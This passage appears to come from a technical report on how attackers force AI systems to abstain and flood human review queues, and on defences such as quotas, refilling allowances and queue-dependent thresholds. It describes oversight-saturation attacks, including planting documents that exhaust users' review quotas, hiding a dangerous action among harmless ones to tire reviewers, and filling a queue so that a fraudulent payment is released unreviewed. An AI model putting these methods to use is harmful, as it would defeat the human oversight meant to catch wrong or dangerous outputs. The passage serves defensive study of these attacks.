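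Generalised risk is the share of all images, including those on which the system abstains, that it answers wrongly. The last column averages this risk over all levels of coverage. IKL-AT was slightly more accurate under attack, but more of its errors came with high confidence.

These models are still far from usable in a service with few reviewers. In another comparison on the same photographs, Sournac and colleagues measured how many attacked images each method could answer if at most 5% of the answers were wrong. TRADES-AWP could answer 26%, IKL-AT 23% and a third method 18%. Sournac and colleagues report that evidential training raised this coverage substantially. But at 26% coverage, a service with 10,000 such requests a day would send 7,400 of them to reviewers.

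The real coverage could be lower, because these attacks searched for wrong labels, not low confidence. The method also helps an attacker who wants abstentions, because the training is meant to make the system unsure enough to abstain when an altered image would otherwise get a wrong label. This improves integrity but adds a case to the queue.

Sournac and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the second term in the loss, accuracy averaged over original and attacked images fell from 71.5% to 20.1%. Training with an ordinary label-changing attack, instead of the one that distorts evidence, barely changed accuracy and reduced the average risk from 6.7% to 6.4%. The benefit therefore seems to come from penalising shifts in the evidence, whichever attack produces them.

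### Raising low scores

A designer can also leave the model alone and adjust its scores. Obadinma and colleagues tested this and several other defences against an attack that lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones. Since the classifiers were right 88% to 97% of the time, the attack mostly lowered confidence. The table gives the calibration error after the attack, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for ResNet-50:

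| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 40% | 42% |
| Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration | 64% | 35% | 40% |
| Standard adversarial training | 43% | 8% | 16% |
| Adversarial training on confidence attacks | 50% | 26% | 32% |
| AAA, which adjusts the model's outputs | 23% | 10% | 7% |
| Compression scaling | 22% | 7% | 10% |

Training on the same kind of attack used in the test worked less well than standard adversarial training, though it reduced accuracy less. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 88% to 84% with the specialised training and to 79% with the standard kind. Obadinma and colleagues also tested three models from a public ranking of robust classifiers. The attack barely affected the calibration of one of them, but that model classified only 62% of images correctly and was poorly calibrated even without an attack.

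Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues devised, did best on two of the three image sets. It assumes that a good classifier is usually right, so that low scores under attack are usually misleading, and moves them into a high, narrow range. If a score $p$ lies in a range that starts at $m$ and has width $w$, and the new range starts at $m'$ and has width $w'$, the new score is

$$p_{\text{new}} = m' + \frac{p - m}{w}\,w'.$$

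Suppose the invented service chooses between two labels, so its top score is never below 0.50, and the designer rescales the scores from 0.50–1.00 to 0.90–1.00. If an attack has lowered a request's score from 0.97 to 0.60, the rescaled score is 0.92, and the service answers because its threshold is 0.90. But a legitimate request that scored 0.60 because the model was unsure also gets 0.92. The service would never abstain, because every score would meet the threshold. If half of the 200 requests that used to score below 0.80 would get wrong answers, daily errors would rise from 48 to 198. The combined burden of errors and reviews would roughly double, from the equivalent of 980 reviews to 1,980.

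If the designer raised the threshold to 0.98, which corresponds to 0.90 on the old scale, the service would abstain on the same requests as before, including the attacked ones. Like ordinary recalibration, compression scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it either hides real uncertainty or has no effect on which requests get an abstention.

The good results in the table don't contradict this, because calibration error is a poor measure of a defence for a system that abstains. A classifier that is right 97% of the time and always gives a score of 0.97 has zero calibration error, but its score is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. A tester should instead compare coverage and selective risk under attack with and without the defence, at the threshold the service would use.

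### The trade-off theorem

Changing which inputs a classifier abstains on, without changing how it labels them, has a cost that no clever choice of inputs can avoid. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved this for classifiers with two classes. They define nominal error as the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier mislabels or withholds, and adversarial error as the share of altered inputs that it mislabels without abstaining. Let $R_a$ be the region of inputs on which it abstains, and let $\tilde R_a$ be a larger region that contains it. If the labels stay the same, then

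$$R_a \subset \tilde R_a \quad \Longrightarrow \quad e_{\text{nom}}(R_a) < e_{\text{nom}}(\tilde R_a) \quad \text{and} \quad e_{\text{adv}}(R_a) > e_{\text{adv}}(\tilde R_a).$$

Abstaining on more inputs reduces adversarial error but increases nominal error. Adversarial error falls because the classifier no longer labels some altered inputs that it used to get wrong, and nominal error rises because it no longer labels some unaltered inputs that it used to get right. This assumes that the added abstention region contains inputs of both kinds. Al Makdah and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments with more than two classes of handwritten digits.

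The theorem doesn't stop training from improving both errors, because training can move the boundary between the labels. It also says nothing in favour of abstention against a denial-of-service attack, since its adversarial error treats every forced abstention as free. A small change to the definition reverses the conclusion. Suppose each abstention on an altered input costs $c$ and each wrong answer costs 1, and that a share $w$ of the altered inputs in the added region would have got wrong answers. Abstaining on the region changes the average cost of an altered input there by

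$$c - w.$$

Abstaining on more inputs therefore helps against an attack only if $w$ is greater than $c$, which is Chow's rule applied to altered inputs. In the invented service, $c$ is 0.1, so the model would have to be wrong on more than one in ten of the added inputs. If the attacker lowers confidence without changing any label, $w$ is zero, and enlarging the abstention region always makes things worse on both counts.

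### When abstaining on planted inputs is free

Another line of theory studies a system that keeps learning while an attacker plants inputs among the ordinary ones. In the model of Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, there are $T$ rounds. In each one, the system receives either an ordinary input, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, or one that an attacker chose. It answers 0 or 1 or abstains, and then learns the correct label. Nobody tells it which inputs the attacker planted. Its total error is

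$$\text{wrong answers on all inputs} + \text{abstentions on ordinary inputs}.$$

The system is not penalized for abstaining on a planted input. Goel and colleagues prove that if the system knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, its total penalty over $T$ inputs is at most of the order of $d^2 \log T$, however many of those inputs the attacker plants. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the possible rules are, and equals the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.

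For example, suppose the right answer is 1 whenever a number between 0 and 1 is at least some unknown cut-off, and ordinary inputs are spread evenly over that range. The system tracks the interval in which the cut-off must lie. An input inside the interval splits it in two, and the system gives the answer that would be right if the cut-off were in the longer part. If that answer is wrong, the cut-off is in the shorter part, so each mistake at least halves the interval. For 10,000 rounds, the invented service's daily traffic, the interval is shorter than 1/10,000 after at most 14 mistakes, and the system then abstains on any input inside it. Ordinary inputs rarely land there, so the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most one.

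This guarantee protects integrity very well, but it doesn't limit forced abstentions. Once the interval is short, the attacker can send a number just inside one end of it. The system abstains, learns the label, and shortens the interval slightly. The attacker can then send a number just inside the new end, and repeat this for as long as they like. Every one of these cases would go to a reviewer, but none would be included in the error formula.

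*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), which corrects some inaccuracies in the original proofs, explains that abstentions on planted inputs aren't counted as errors so that the error doesn't grow with the number of planted inputs. Counting them would make a good guarantee impossible in the cut-off example. The attacker could always pick an input on which the remaining rules disagree, so the model would have to abstain or risk an error in every round.

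*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the bound on mistakes to the order of $d \log T$, with at most two expected abstentions on ordinary inputs, but does not change what the guarantee covers. For $d = 1$ and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, the paper's formula allows at most 32 mistakes.

The problem is much harder when the system doesn't know the distribution of ordinary inputs. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that the total error must then be at least of the order of $\sqrt{T}$ for some rules with $d = 1$. In the proof, the attacker divides 10,000 rounds into 100 blocks of 100, each with its own kind of input, and makes one random block the ordinary one. The system can't tell which block is ordinary, so each abstention has a one-in-100 chance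 of counting as an error. Until the block's one informative input turns up, a guess has a similar chance of being wrong. Over 10,000 rounds, this adds up to errors on the order of 100. Blanchard and colleagues showed that a system can trade one kind of error for the other if the attacker fixes the planted inputs in advance. For any $0 \le a < 1$, it can keep mistakes to the order of $T^{a}$ if it accepts on the order of $d\,T^{1-a}$ abstentions on ordinary inputs.

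Free abstention suits some systems. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early. If it abstains, it waits for the real answer, as a processor that never guesses would. An attacker who forces abstentions can take away the speed-up but can't make the program slower than it would be without guessing.

### Limiting the number of "don't know" replies

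Some learning systems limit how often anyone can make them abstain. In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh proposed "knows what it knows" learning, in which the system must never give a wrong answer but may reply "don't know" a limited number of times. The limit holds even if an attacker chooses the inputs.

The simplest case has a finite set of $N$ candidate rules, one of which is correct. The system keeps every rule that agrees with all the labels so far. If the remaining rules all give the same answer to a new input, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it replies "don't know" and then learns the correct label. At least one of the remaining rules must have been wrong about that input, so the system discards it. The correct rule always survives, so

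$$\text{number of "don't know" replies} \le N - 1.$$

With 1,000 candidate rules, the hypothetical service would send its reviewers at most 999 cases over its lifetime, even under attack. Reviewing them all would take about a day and a half.

The limit can't be lower in general. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, and each rule labels a different one of them as fraudulent and the rest as honest. An attacker who knows which rule is correct can ask about the honest inputs one by one. Each label removes only one rule, so a system that must never be wrong has to reply "don't know" 999 times. A system that is allowed to make mistakes could instead follow the majority of the remaining rules. Each mistake would remove at least half of them, so it would make at most nine.

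The bound also depends on strong assumptions. The correct rule must be among the candidates and must not change over time. Every "don't know" must lead to a label, and every label must be right. If reviewers get one case in 50 wrong, 999 reviews would produce about 20 wrong labels. Any one of them can make the system discard the correct rule, after which it might give wrong answers with complete confidence.

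The number of rules is an even bigger obstacle for neural networks. A network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so a limit of $N-1$ abstentions has no practical effect. Goel and colleagues point out that when an attacker controls the inputs, the number of abstentions in this framework can be as large as the number of possible inputs, which is infinite in the cut-off example. The bound is useful mainly for small systems with a known list of rules, such as a program that identifies which of a few hundred fixed invoice formats a supplier uses.

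## Limiting how much review each user can consume

Even if training can't stop an attacker from forcing abstentions, an operator can limit how many reviews each user gets. *Securing Agentic AI* uses the term "oversight saturation attack" for a flood of trivial items that need human review. A per-user limit is the most direct defence when the flood comes from a single account.

### Counting abstentions instead of requests

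Many online services limit the number of requests per account, which protects servers but does little for reviewers. Suppose the invented service allows each user 200 requests a day. An honest user who sends all 200 causes about ten abstentions, but an attacker who knows how to make the model unsure can cause 200, more than the 140 free places in the queue. A request limit alone could hold that attacker to five reviews a day only by limiting every user to five requests a day.

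A limit of five abstentions a day lets users send any number of requests that the model can answer. Since the service abstains on one ordinary request in 20, a user who sends 20 requests a day would go over the limit about once in 3,000 days. A user who sends 50 would go over about one day in 26, and a user who sends 100 would go over on 38% of days. Heavy users therefore need a larger quota, such as 5% of their requests. An attacker could enlarge such a quota by sending easy requests, but would need 20 of them to gain one review.

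The operator should also keep the request limit, because it slows an attacker who has to search for inputs. If each forced abstention takes 265 queries, as it did for one of the image classifiers, an account with 200 requests a day can't cause one a day. The request limit doesn't slow an attacker who prepares the inputs on another model.

Cases also differ in how long they take to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) studies patent offices, courts and journals that receive more AI-written submissions than they can check. The load on reviewers is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes, so limiting only the number gives people a reason to put more into each submission. In the invented service, five 30-minute cases would take as much time as 50 ordinary ones. A quota of 15 minutes of reviewer time would prevent this, although the last case can run over the limit.

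### Four ways to share the reviewers

Websites that pay outside researchers for reports of security flaws already limit how much review each user can consume. A person has to check every report, and AI has made poor reports easy to write. These reports can overload reviewers, just as cases that a model abstains on can.

The simplest limit is a fixed quota. When the model abstains, the service adds the case to the review queue only if the account has used fewer than five reviews since midnight. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit* gives new accounts six submissions a week and lets them have only one awaiting review at a time. The one-at-a-time rule suits a queue well, because an account can't add cases faster than reviewers finish them. A quota that resets at midnight, though, lets a user use five reviews just before midnight and five more just after.

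A refilling allowance, which network engineers call a token bucket, narrows this gap. Each account can hold up to $B$ reviews, spends one per abstention, and gets $r$ back per day. Over $t$ days it can use at most

$$B + rt.$$

With $B = 5$ and $r = 1$, an account can use 12 reviews in a week, compared with 35 under a daily quota of five.

An operator can also make the refill depend on the results of reviews. HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions* gives researchers with a weak record three trial reports. As soon as any of their reports proves valid, they get all three back. Otherwise, they wait 90 days after using the third. This works because a valid report is useful to the company that receives it. An abstaining service has no such test, because a reviewer may be unable to tell an abstention forced by an attacker from one caused by an honest user's difficult request.

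A third method gives each account its own queue. Reviewers take one case from each queue in turn, so an account with 400 cases gets no more turns per round than an account with one. This wastes no capacity, because reviewers can work through the flooding account's remaining cases when the other queues are empty.

Finally, the operator can reserve reviewers for trusted users. Suppose accounts with a good record cause 300 of the 500 daily cases, and two of the four reviewers serve only them. The other two reviewers can decide 320 cases a day and normally receive 200. Other users can no longer delay trusted users' cases, but an attacker now needs only 120 forced abstentions a day to use up the spare capacity for everyone else, compared with 140 before. Letting the reserved reviewers take other users' cases when idle would restore the lost capacity of 20 cases.

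The table shows what happens if one untrusted account causes 400 abstentions just as the reviewers start work:

| Method | Wait for the next honest case | Attacker's cases reviewed that day |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 hours | 400 |
| Quota of five | 3 minutes | 5 |
| Allowance of five, refilling by one a day | 3 minutes | 5, then 1 on later days |
| Separate queues served in turn | Up to 3 minutes | About 140 |
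| Two reviewers reserved for trusted users | None for trusted users, 10 working hours for others | 320 |

Reserved capacity needs a way for newcomers to earn trust. GitHub (2026) plans to require a track record for its public program and give more attention to an invited group that recruits from that program. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) goes further. The team behind Node.js, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, received over 30 reports in a month, more than it could handle. Since 19 February 2026, researchers without a record have had to contact the team in a chat group instead of submitting through HackerOne. Newcomers couldn't build a record if every program adopted this rule.

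### A simulated flood of an approval queue

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, simulated a per-participant quota in a dataspace, a network in which organisations share data under contracts that software enforces. In their design, AI agents draft changes to the sharing rules, and a person must approve each draft before it takes effect. An attacker could stall everyone's changes by submitting many harmless drafts.

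The design limits how many flagged drafts an approver may handle in each period. Further drafts wait in a queue whose length is public, so outsiders can see when approvers are under pressure to pass drafts without careful review. Each participant's quota applies earlier, at the gateway where participants submit drafts. The gateway slows only the participant who floods it.

With one participant flooding the queue, the quota had this effect:

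| | Without a quota | With a quota |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drafts served | 3,340 | 7,116 |
| Flooder's drafts served | 3,860 | 84 |
| Total | 7,200 | 7,200 |

The quota cut the flooder's share of the approvers' work from 54% to about 1%. The total work didn't change, and it equals the most that three approvers with 20 reviews each could do in the simulation's 120 periods. The approvers therefore had no spare time in either run, and some ordinary drafts may have had to wait even with the quota.

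A quota also can't help if ordinary demand is too high. If $N$ participants each submit $\lambda$ drafts per period and a share $s$ of these needs review, then $K$ approvers who can each do $C$ reviews keep up only if

$$N\lambda s \le KC.$$

At the lowest drafting rate Lee and Lee tried, three approvers could serve 200 participants under the stricter of two review rules, but with 500 participants the queue grew without limit.

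They also simulated a version in which each participant reviews its own drafts and only the most sensitive changes go to a central team. No ordinary participant's queue changed in any of the 144 flooding tests. This suits a service whose customers are companies with their own staff, since an attacker who floods one company's reviewers can't affect another's.

The simulation is good evidence that a quota limits the harm one flooder can do. It is weaker evidence for a service open to the public, because participants in a dataspace are organisations with contracts and credentials, and an attacker can't easily pose as 28 of them.

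### One attacker with 28 accounts

A quota of five reviews limits an attacker with one account to five of the 140 free places. With 28 accounts, the same attacker can fill all 140 without exceeding the quota on any of them. Security engineers call this a Sybil attack. Separate queues have the same weakness, because each new account gets its own turn.

Extra accounts can be very cheap. Many platforms text new users a code to check that they have a phone, and University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what dealers charge to get past this check. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, so 28 accounts would cost about $7, $3 and $138. But when the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large dealer's service worked only 21% of the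 time. Even at that rate, 28 American accounts would cost about $35, and the attacker could use them every day.

Cutting the quota from five to one would force the attacker to buy 140 accounts, which adds about $29 to the American price. An honest user who sends 20 requests a day would also exceed the limit on 26% of days. A slow refill hurts the attacker more. With an allowance of five that refills by one a day, 28 accounts can fill the queue on the first day but cause only 28 abstentions a day after that. The attacker would need 140 accounts to fill the free places every day.

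The operator can also make each account more expensive to obtain by requiring an identity check, as Bugcrowd and HackerOne do before researchers can take part in paid programs. People can still get around some checks by buying verified accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a seller of TikTok accounts who advertises some as having passed China's real-name check. Identity checks also shut out people who have no accepted document or who have good reason to stay anonymous.

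A deposit would cost an attacker money without revealing anyone's identity. If each review required a $5 deposit, refunded unless the reviewer found abuse, 140 forced abstentions would tie up $700 a day. But an attacker whose inputs look like honest difficult requests would get the money back. Keeping the deposit in doubtful cases would punish honest users, and some people can't afford even a refundable $5.

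Naito objects to payment in general, because a fee high enough to trouble a rich submitter would exclude many others. Instead, *Flow-by-Flow* sets four requirements for accepting submissions beyond a person's free allowance:

- The process must not judge the submission's content.
- It must not use up reviewers' time.
- A verified person must pay the cost in their own time.
- Each submission must carry its own cost, so that nobody can clear a batch at once.

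The free allowance also belongs to a verified person. Without verification, people would get round the limit with extra accounts.

Naito's example that meets all four requirements is waiting at an office that checks the submitter's identity at the start and end. An ordinary wait might be two hours, and a submission with eight times the permitted load would require 16 hours. If the invented service required two hours for each case over the quota, 140 such cases a day would take 280 hours. Hiring people to wait at $30 an hour would cost $8,400 a day, whereas unverified accounts would cost about $7 once.

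The wait has to be far longer than the review for this to work. If users waited only three minutes, as long as a review takes, one hired person could fill all 140 free places in seven hours. Even a long wait won't stop someone who gains enough from each submission. In Naito's example, with twice the permitted load, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter someone whose time costs 30 an hour from making a submission worth 10,000.

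Long waits are hardest on disabled people, people who live far from an office, and people who can't spare the time. Naito suggests waivers, also limited per person, and doesn't recommend the waiting scheme as it stands. A limit tied to a verified identity is more practical, and in Naito's model it is the part whose benefit is most robust to changes in the assumptions.

### When innocent users send the requests

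Per-user limits are based on the assumption that the person who sends a request caused the abstention, which is false when an attacker plants a document. In the earlier example of a jammed question, each of the 150 users has used only one of their five reviews, so no quota stops any of them.

A quota makes the attack worse if the planted text affects one person repeatedly. Suppose someone adds a harmful line to a file that a company's assistant reads with every request. After five requests, the employee has no reviews left that day, even for unrelated work. An attacker could do this to deprive a competitor of review without needing an account.

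The service should therefore also count abstentions by what the model read. For each request, it records the documents, who added them and which website they came from. It then divides each document's abstentions by the number of times the model read it, because the count alone can mislead. Suppose the planted document appeared in 150 requests, all of which led to abstentions, while a popular help page appeared in those 150 and 1,850 others. The help page would have about 240 abstentions, more than the planted document, but its rate would be only 12%, compared with 100%.

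When a document stands out, the service can group the cases that involve it and send one to a reviewer. If the document is harmful, the operator removes it and the service reruns the waiting requests without it, so one review replaces 150. If the abstention was correct, the reviewer's decision can still apply to all the users who asked the same question.

Automatic removal would be risky, because some harmless documents will be flagged by chance. Suppose the service reads 2,500 documents 20 times each in a day and flags any with five or more abstentions. About six harmless documents a day would reach that number. An attacker could also get an honest document removed, such as a bad review of their restaurant, by repeatedly asking difficult questions that make the system retrieve it. The service can make this harder by counting how many established users a document has affected, instead of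 how many requests, and by letting a person decide on removal.

Attackers can spread their text over many documents, just as they spread requests over many accounts. Grouping documents by uploader or website helps if those are harder to replace than the documents. But blocking a whole website because of one page may remove a lot of useful material, so the operator should block the page first and widen the block only if other pages on the site cause the same problem.

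For vehicles, the equivalent is to group requests by place. If boxes beside a narrow lane stop 40 cars in an hour, a limit on each car won't help because each one requests review only once. A remote agent could instead review the scene once and apply the answer to other cars there for ten minutes, which would take six reviews an hour instead of 40. The answer should cover only the boxes, and each car must still check whether a pedestrian has stepped into the lane. The operator can also reroute other cars until someone clears the boxes.

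### What to do with a case over the quota

Refusing to review cases over the quota protects the reviewers but leaves the user without an answer. This mainly harms people whose requests the model abstains on most often. Suppose the service abstains on 20% of requests in a language it handles poorly, compared with 5% overall. A speaker of that language who sends 20 requests a day would exceed a quota of five reviews a day on about 20% of days, while other users who send as many would almost never exceed it. Comparing these rates across groups before launch would show whether some groups need a larger quota.

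Releasing the model's answer without review avoids that harm, but an attacker can then use up the quota with five harmless requests and send a harmful one. If the service released unreviewed answers only when the whole queue was full, the attacker would first have to fill 140 places, which takes 28 times as many requests.

If a delay does little harm, the operator can instead put cases over the quota at the back of the queue. Reviewers would usually have time for them on an ordinary day, but during an attack the cases would wait, and the service should tell the users who submitted them about the delay. If the fallback for these cases is a simpler model, it should handle only requests for which the operator would accept its answers without review.

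Limiting how many cases reach reviewers can also keep fatigue from worsening their decisions. In one of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one dangerous action among 50 harmless ones. A guard that sent 88% of routine actions to a person tired the simulated reviewer so much that the dangerous action had a 40% chance of approval. If the system refused every case after a source's first five, the reviewer would see only those five from the attacker, before tiring.

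Users also need a way to appeal, and appeals need a limit. If the same four reviewers handle appeals, an attacker can fill their day with appeals instead. Naito proposes that other staff decide hardship waivers using formal criteria, which keeps these requests away from the reviewers but can create a second queue.

### Different thresholds for approved users

AI companies already treat the same request differently depending on who sends it. Security professionals need to analyse malware and test attacks, and safeguards often block this work because criminals ask for the same things. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved users fewer such blocks, in three tiers:

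| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of power grids and other critical systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

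OpenAI's Daybreak program has two approved tiers, Blue and Red, with Red requiring more trust. According to OpenAI, Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. The setting that reduces refusals is off by default and must be turned on for each request.

Chow's rule explains why a safeguard can reasonably use different thresholds for different users. If a harmful answer is as bad as 1,000 needless blocks, the safeguard should block any request whose chance of harm is above 0.1%. Suppose one in 200 anonymous users who ask for a certain exploit would misuse it. The safeguard should block their requests. If only one in 5,000 users approved by an identity check would misuse it, the safeguard should answer the same request from them, because the check has lowered the chance of harm to 0.02%.

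A higher threshold for blocking should also make it harder for attackers to force false positives on approved users, because planted text has to look more dangerous to trigger the safeguard. It doesn't remove the problem, since Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked when doing permitted work, and every tier prohibits some activities, including denial-of-service attacks.

The tiers create new ways to lose access. If an organisation in either of the two higher tiers has more users in Anthropic's developer console than it is approved for, all its workspaces lose access to the program until it is back within the limit. Administrators count toward the limit.

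Approval also depends on human review. Anthropic said Red Team decisions were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. The company asks for one application per organisation and makes rejected applicants wait seven days before they reapply, which limits how much staff time any one applicant can use. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait.

These programs exclude some legitimate users as well as attackers. Independent researchers can't apply for either company's higher tiers. Anthropic may also reject organisations whose identity it can't confirm, or which work in places where someone could force them to hand over access. A small security firm in such a place may be limited to the standard safeguards even if all its work is legitimate.

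A trusted account is also worth more to a thief. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September 2026, individual members have needed a passkey (a login key) stored on a physical device, in addition to a government ID check. Members without one return to standard access. These checks make it harder to steal an account or run many, but they don't stop an approved person from misusing their own.

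## Changing the threshold under load, and what that costs in safety

Quotas can't stop an attacker who has many accounts, or who plants a document that honest users' requests retrieve. When more cases arrive than the reviewers can handle, the operator can lower the threshold, so the service answers requests it would normally send to a person. This shortens the queue, but some of the extra answers are wrong.

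### A price that rises with the queue

Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.90 when a review costs a tenth as much as an error. That price is the same for every review, but a case that joins a long queue also delays the cases behind it. If the delay makes a review cost a fifth as much as an error, the threshold falls to 0.80. In general, if $c_r(Q)$ is the cost of a review when $Q$ cases are already waiting, the threshold is

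$$t(Q) = 1 - \frac{c_r(Q)}{c_e}.$$

The invented service could weight a review at 0.10 of an error when the queue is empty and add 0.001 for each waiting case. The threshold would then be 0.88 with 20 cases waiting and 0.80 with 100.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, developed a rule of this kind for social networks. In their model, at most one post arrives in each period. Software immediately keeps or removes it, and also decides whether to put it in a queue for human review. A wrong decision does harm in every period until a reviewer reverses it or people stop looking at the post. For posts of type $k$, let $r_k$ be the expected harm per period if the software decides alone, $\ell_k$ the number of periods for which people view the post, and $Q_k$ the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The software sends a new post for review only if

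$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k.$$

The left side is the harm a review could prevent, scaled by a constant $\beta$, and the right side represents the delay one more case would cause. With two types of post and a longest lifetime of 200 periods, the recommended $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{2 \times 200}$, or 1/20. For posts with the full lifetime, a type with an expected harm of 0.5 per period gets reviews while no more than five such posts are waiting, and a type with an expected harm of 0.1 gets them only while no more than one is. Reviewers then work on whichever type has the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how quickly they can review each type.

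Lykouris and Weng compare the rule with an ideal planner who has the same reviewers but whose chosen posts never wait. If $K$ is the number of types, $\ell_{\max}$ the longest lifetime, and $w$ the number of periods over which the planner may pool the reviewers' time, the rule's extra loss per period is at most of the order of

$$w\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}} + K.$$

With a fixed threshold, the extra loss can grow in proportion to $\ell_{\max}$, so it can quadruple if posts stay visible four times as long, while the main term of the bound doubles. In a simulation where the number of reviewers fell from nine to two for a fifth of the time, the rule's extra loss stayed close to zero. A policy that adjusted to staffing but ignored the queue did much worse.

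Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the same idea to a language model with human experts behind it. The model answers each question many times, and the system uses the agreement between the answers as a confidence level. With $b$ questions waiting at time $t$, the best policy sends a question to the experts if the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

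$$\tau_t(b) = 1 - \frac{M_t(b)}{c_e},$$

where $M_t(b)$ is the cost of the expert's time plus the expected cost of the extra congestion. This is Chow's rule with a price that depends on the queue. In their main experiments, an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each waiting question cost 0.03 per round. By their formula, the threshold could then never exceed 0.69, even with nobody waiting. It fell as the queue grew, and once eight questions were waiting the queue was full and the system released every answer.

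The system can learn the model's accuracy only from the experts' reviews, because it gets no feedback on the answers it releases. A few unrepresentative reviews could lead it to classify a confidence level as safe and stop sending those questions to the experts, so it would get no further reviews to correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming that accuracy is low until enough reviews show otherwise. On medical exam questions, where agreement between answers was a poor guide to accuracy, a policy that treated agreement as a reliable guide had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of their best version.

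Neither paper accounts for an attacker. Lykouris and Weng let the number of arrivals vary over time, so their guarantee covers a surge of ordinary posts. But they assume the harm in each type of post follows a fixed distribution, which an attacker could change by sending harmless posts that look like a harmful type. These would fill that type's queue until the rule stopped sending posts of that type for review. Saketos and colleagues assume all questions come independently from one source. In their experimental setting, anyone could switch off review for everybody by keeping eight questions waiting.

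### What 200 forced abstentions buy

Suppose an attacker forces 200 abstentions a day in the invented service. At a threshold of 0.90, the reviewers receive 700 cases and can decide 640. The table shows what lower thresholds would do, if the attacker's requests score below 0.80 and the 300 ordinary requests between 0.80 and 0.90, one in six of which would get a wrong answer, are spread evenly over that range:

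| Threshold | Price of a review that justifies it | Cases for review | Extra errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% of an error | 700 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 12% | 640 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 15% | 550 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 400 | 50 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.80 easily solves the capacity problem, but it raises daily errors from about 48 to 98. The attacker has therefore caused 50 extra wrong answers, one for every four forced abstentions, and honest users receive them. Most of these errors are avoidable, because the reviewers were only 60 cases over their limit. Under the price rule above, the threshold would settle near 0.88, with about 20 cases waiting and ten extra errors a day. A gradual rule therefore adds far fewer errors than a switch between a normal and an emergency threshold.

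Even these figures leave out any extra work that wrong answers create for the reviewers. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose undetected errors come back later as corrections and complaints. They show that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if review and expected rework together take less time than doing the task by hand. The same reasoning applies to a lower threshold. Since one in six of the released answers is wrong, releasing them saves time only if correcting an average error takes less than 18 minutes, the time needed for six reviews. If each correction took 15 minutes, the 50 extra errors would take as much time as 250 of the 300 reviews saved. The reviewers would have the equivalent of 650 cases a day, which is still over capacity.

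Their model also predicts that reviewers will loosen their own standards as the queue grows. Time spent on one case then delays more of the others, so a reviewer trying to minimise total losses lets more low-risk outputs through unchecked and checks the rest less closely. An operator who lowers the threshold during a flood may therefore be removing cases from review just as the remaining reviews get worse.

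### A flood before the input that matters

The count of 50 errors applies to an attacker who doesn't care which answers are wrong. An attacker who wants a wrong answer to a particular request can fill the queue first and then send that request, a method that also works against a service that fails open.

Suppose the invented service approves payments, and an attacker has a fraudulent one that the model would approve with a score of 0.84. Normally the service sends it to a reviewer, who would probably reject it. But if the service lowers its threshold as the queue grows, the threshold reaches 0.84 when 60 cases are waiting. The attacker sends 60 requests that score below 0.84 just as the reviewers start work, then sends the payment, which the service approves without review. The attack takes 61 requests and a few minutes. An operator who looked only at that day's averages would see a short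 queue in the morning and one extra error.

Chow's rule gives no protection here. It releases an answer with a score of 0.84 because such answers are assumed to be wrong about 16% of the time, but the attacker has picked one that is certainly wrong. It also uses the average cost of an error, and the attacker will look for an expensive one. The attacker can check that the threshold has dropped by sending a harmless request that usually goes to review, then send the payment if the answer comes back at once.

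Turan also ran the flooding simulation with a guard that sent 26% of routine actions to a human reviewer instead of 88%. The reviewer then caught the dangerous action until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones. At about 110, the attack succeeded 10% of the time, and by 250 it succeeded about 80% of the time. Turan describes the benefit as headroom, which seems right. But the simulation assumes that the guard still sends the dangerous action to the reviewer. It leaves out dangerous actions that score just low enough in risk for the looser guard to let them through.

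### Thresholds that follow feedback

An operator could adjust the threshold according to recent errors instead of the queue. The best-known method is adaptive conformal inference, which *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced for data that change over time. The system returns a set of possible answers that is meant to omit the right one no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. The user can act on a set that contains a single answer, while a set that contains every possible answer is in effect an abstention.

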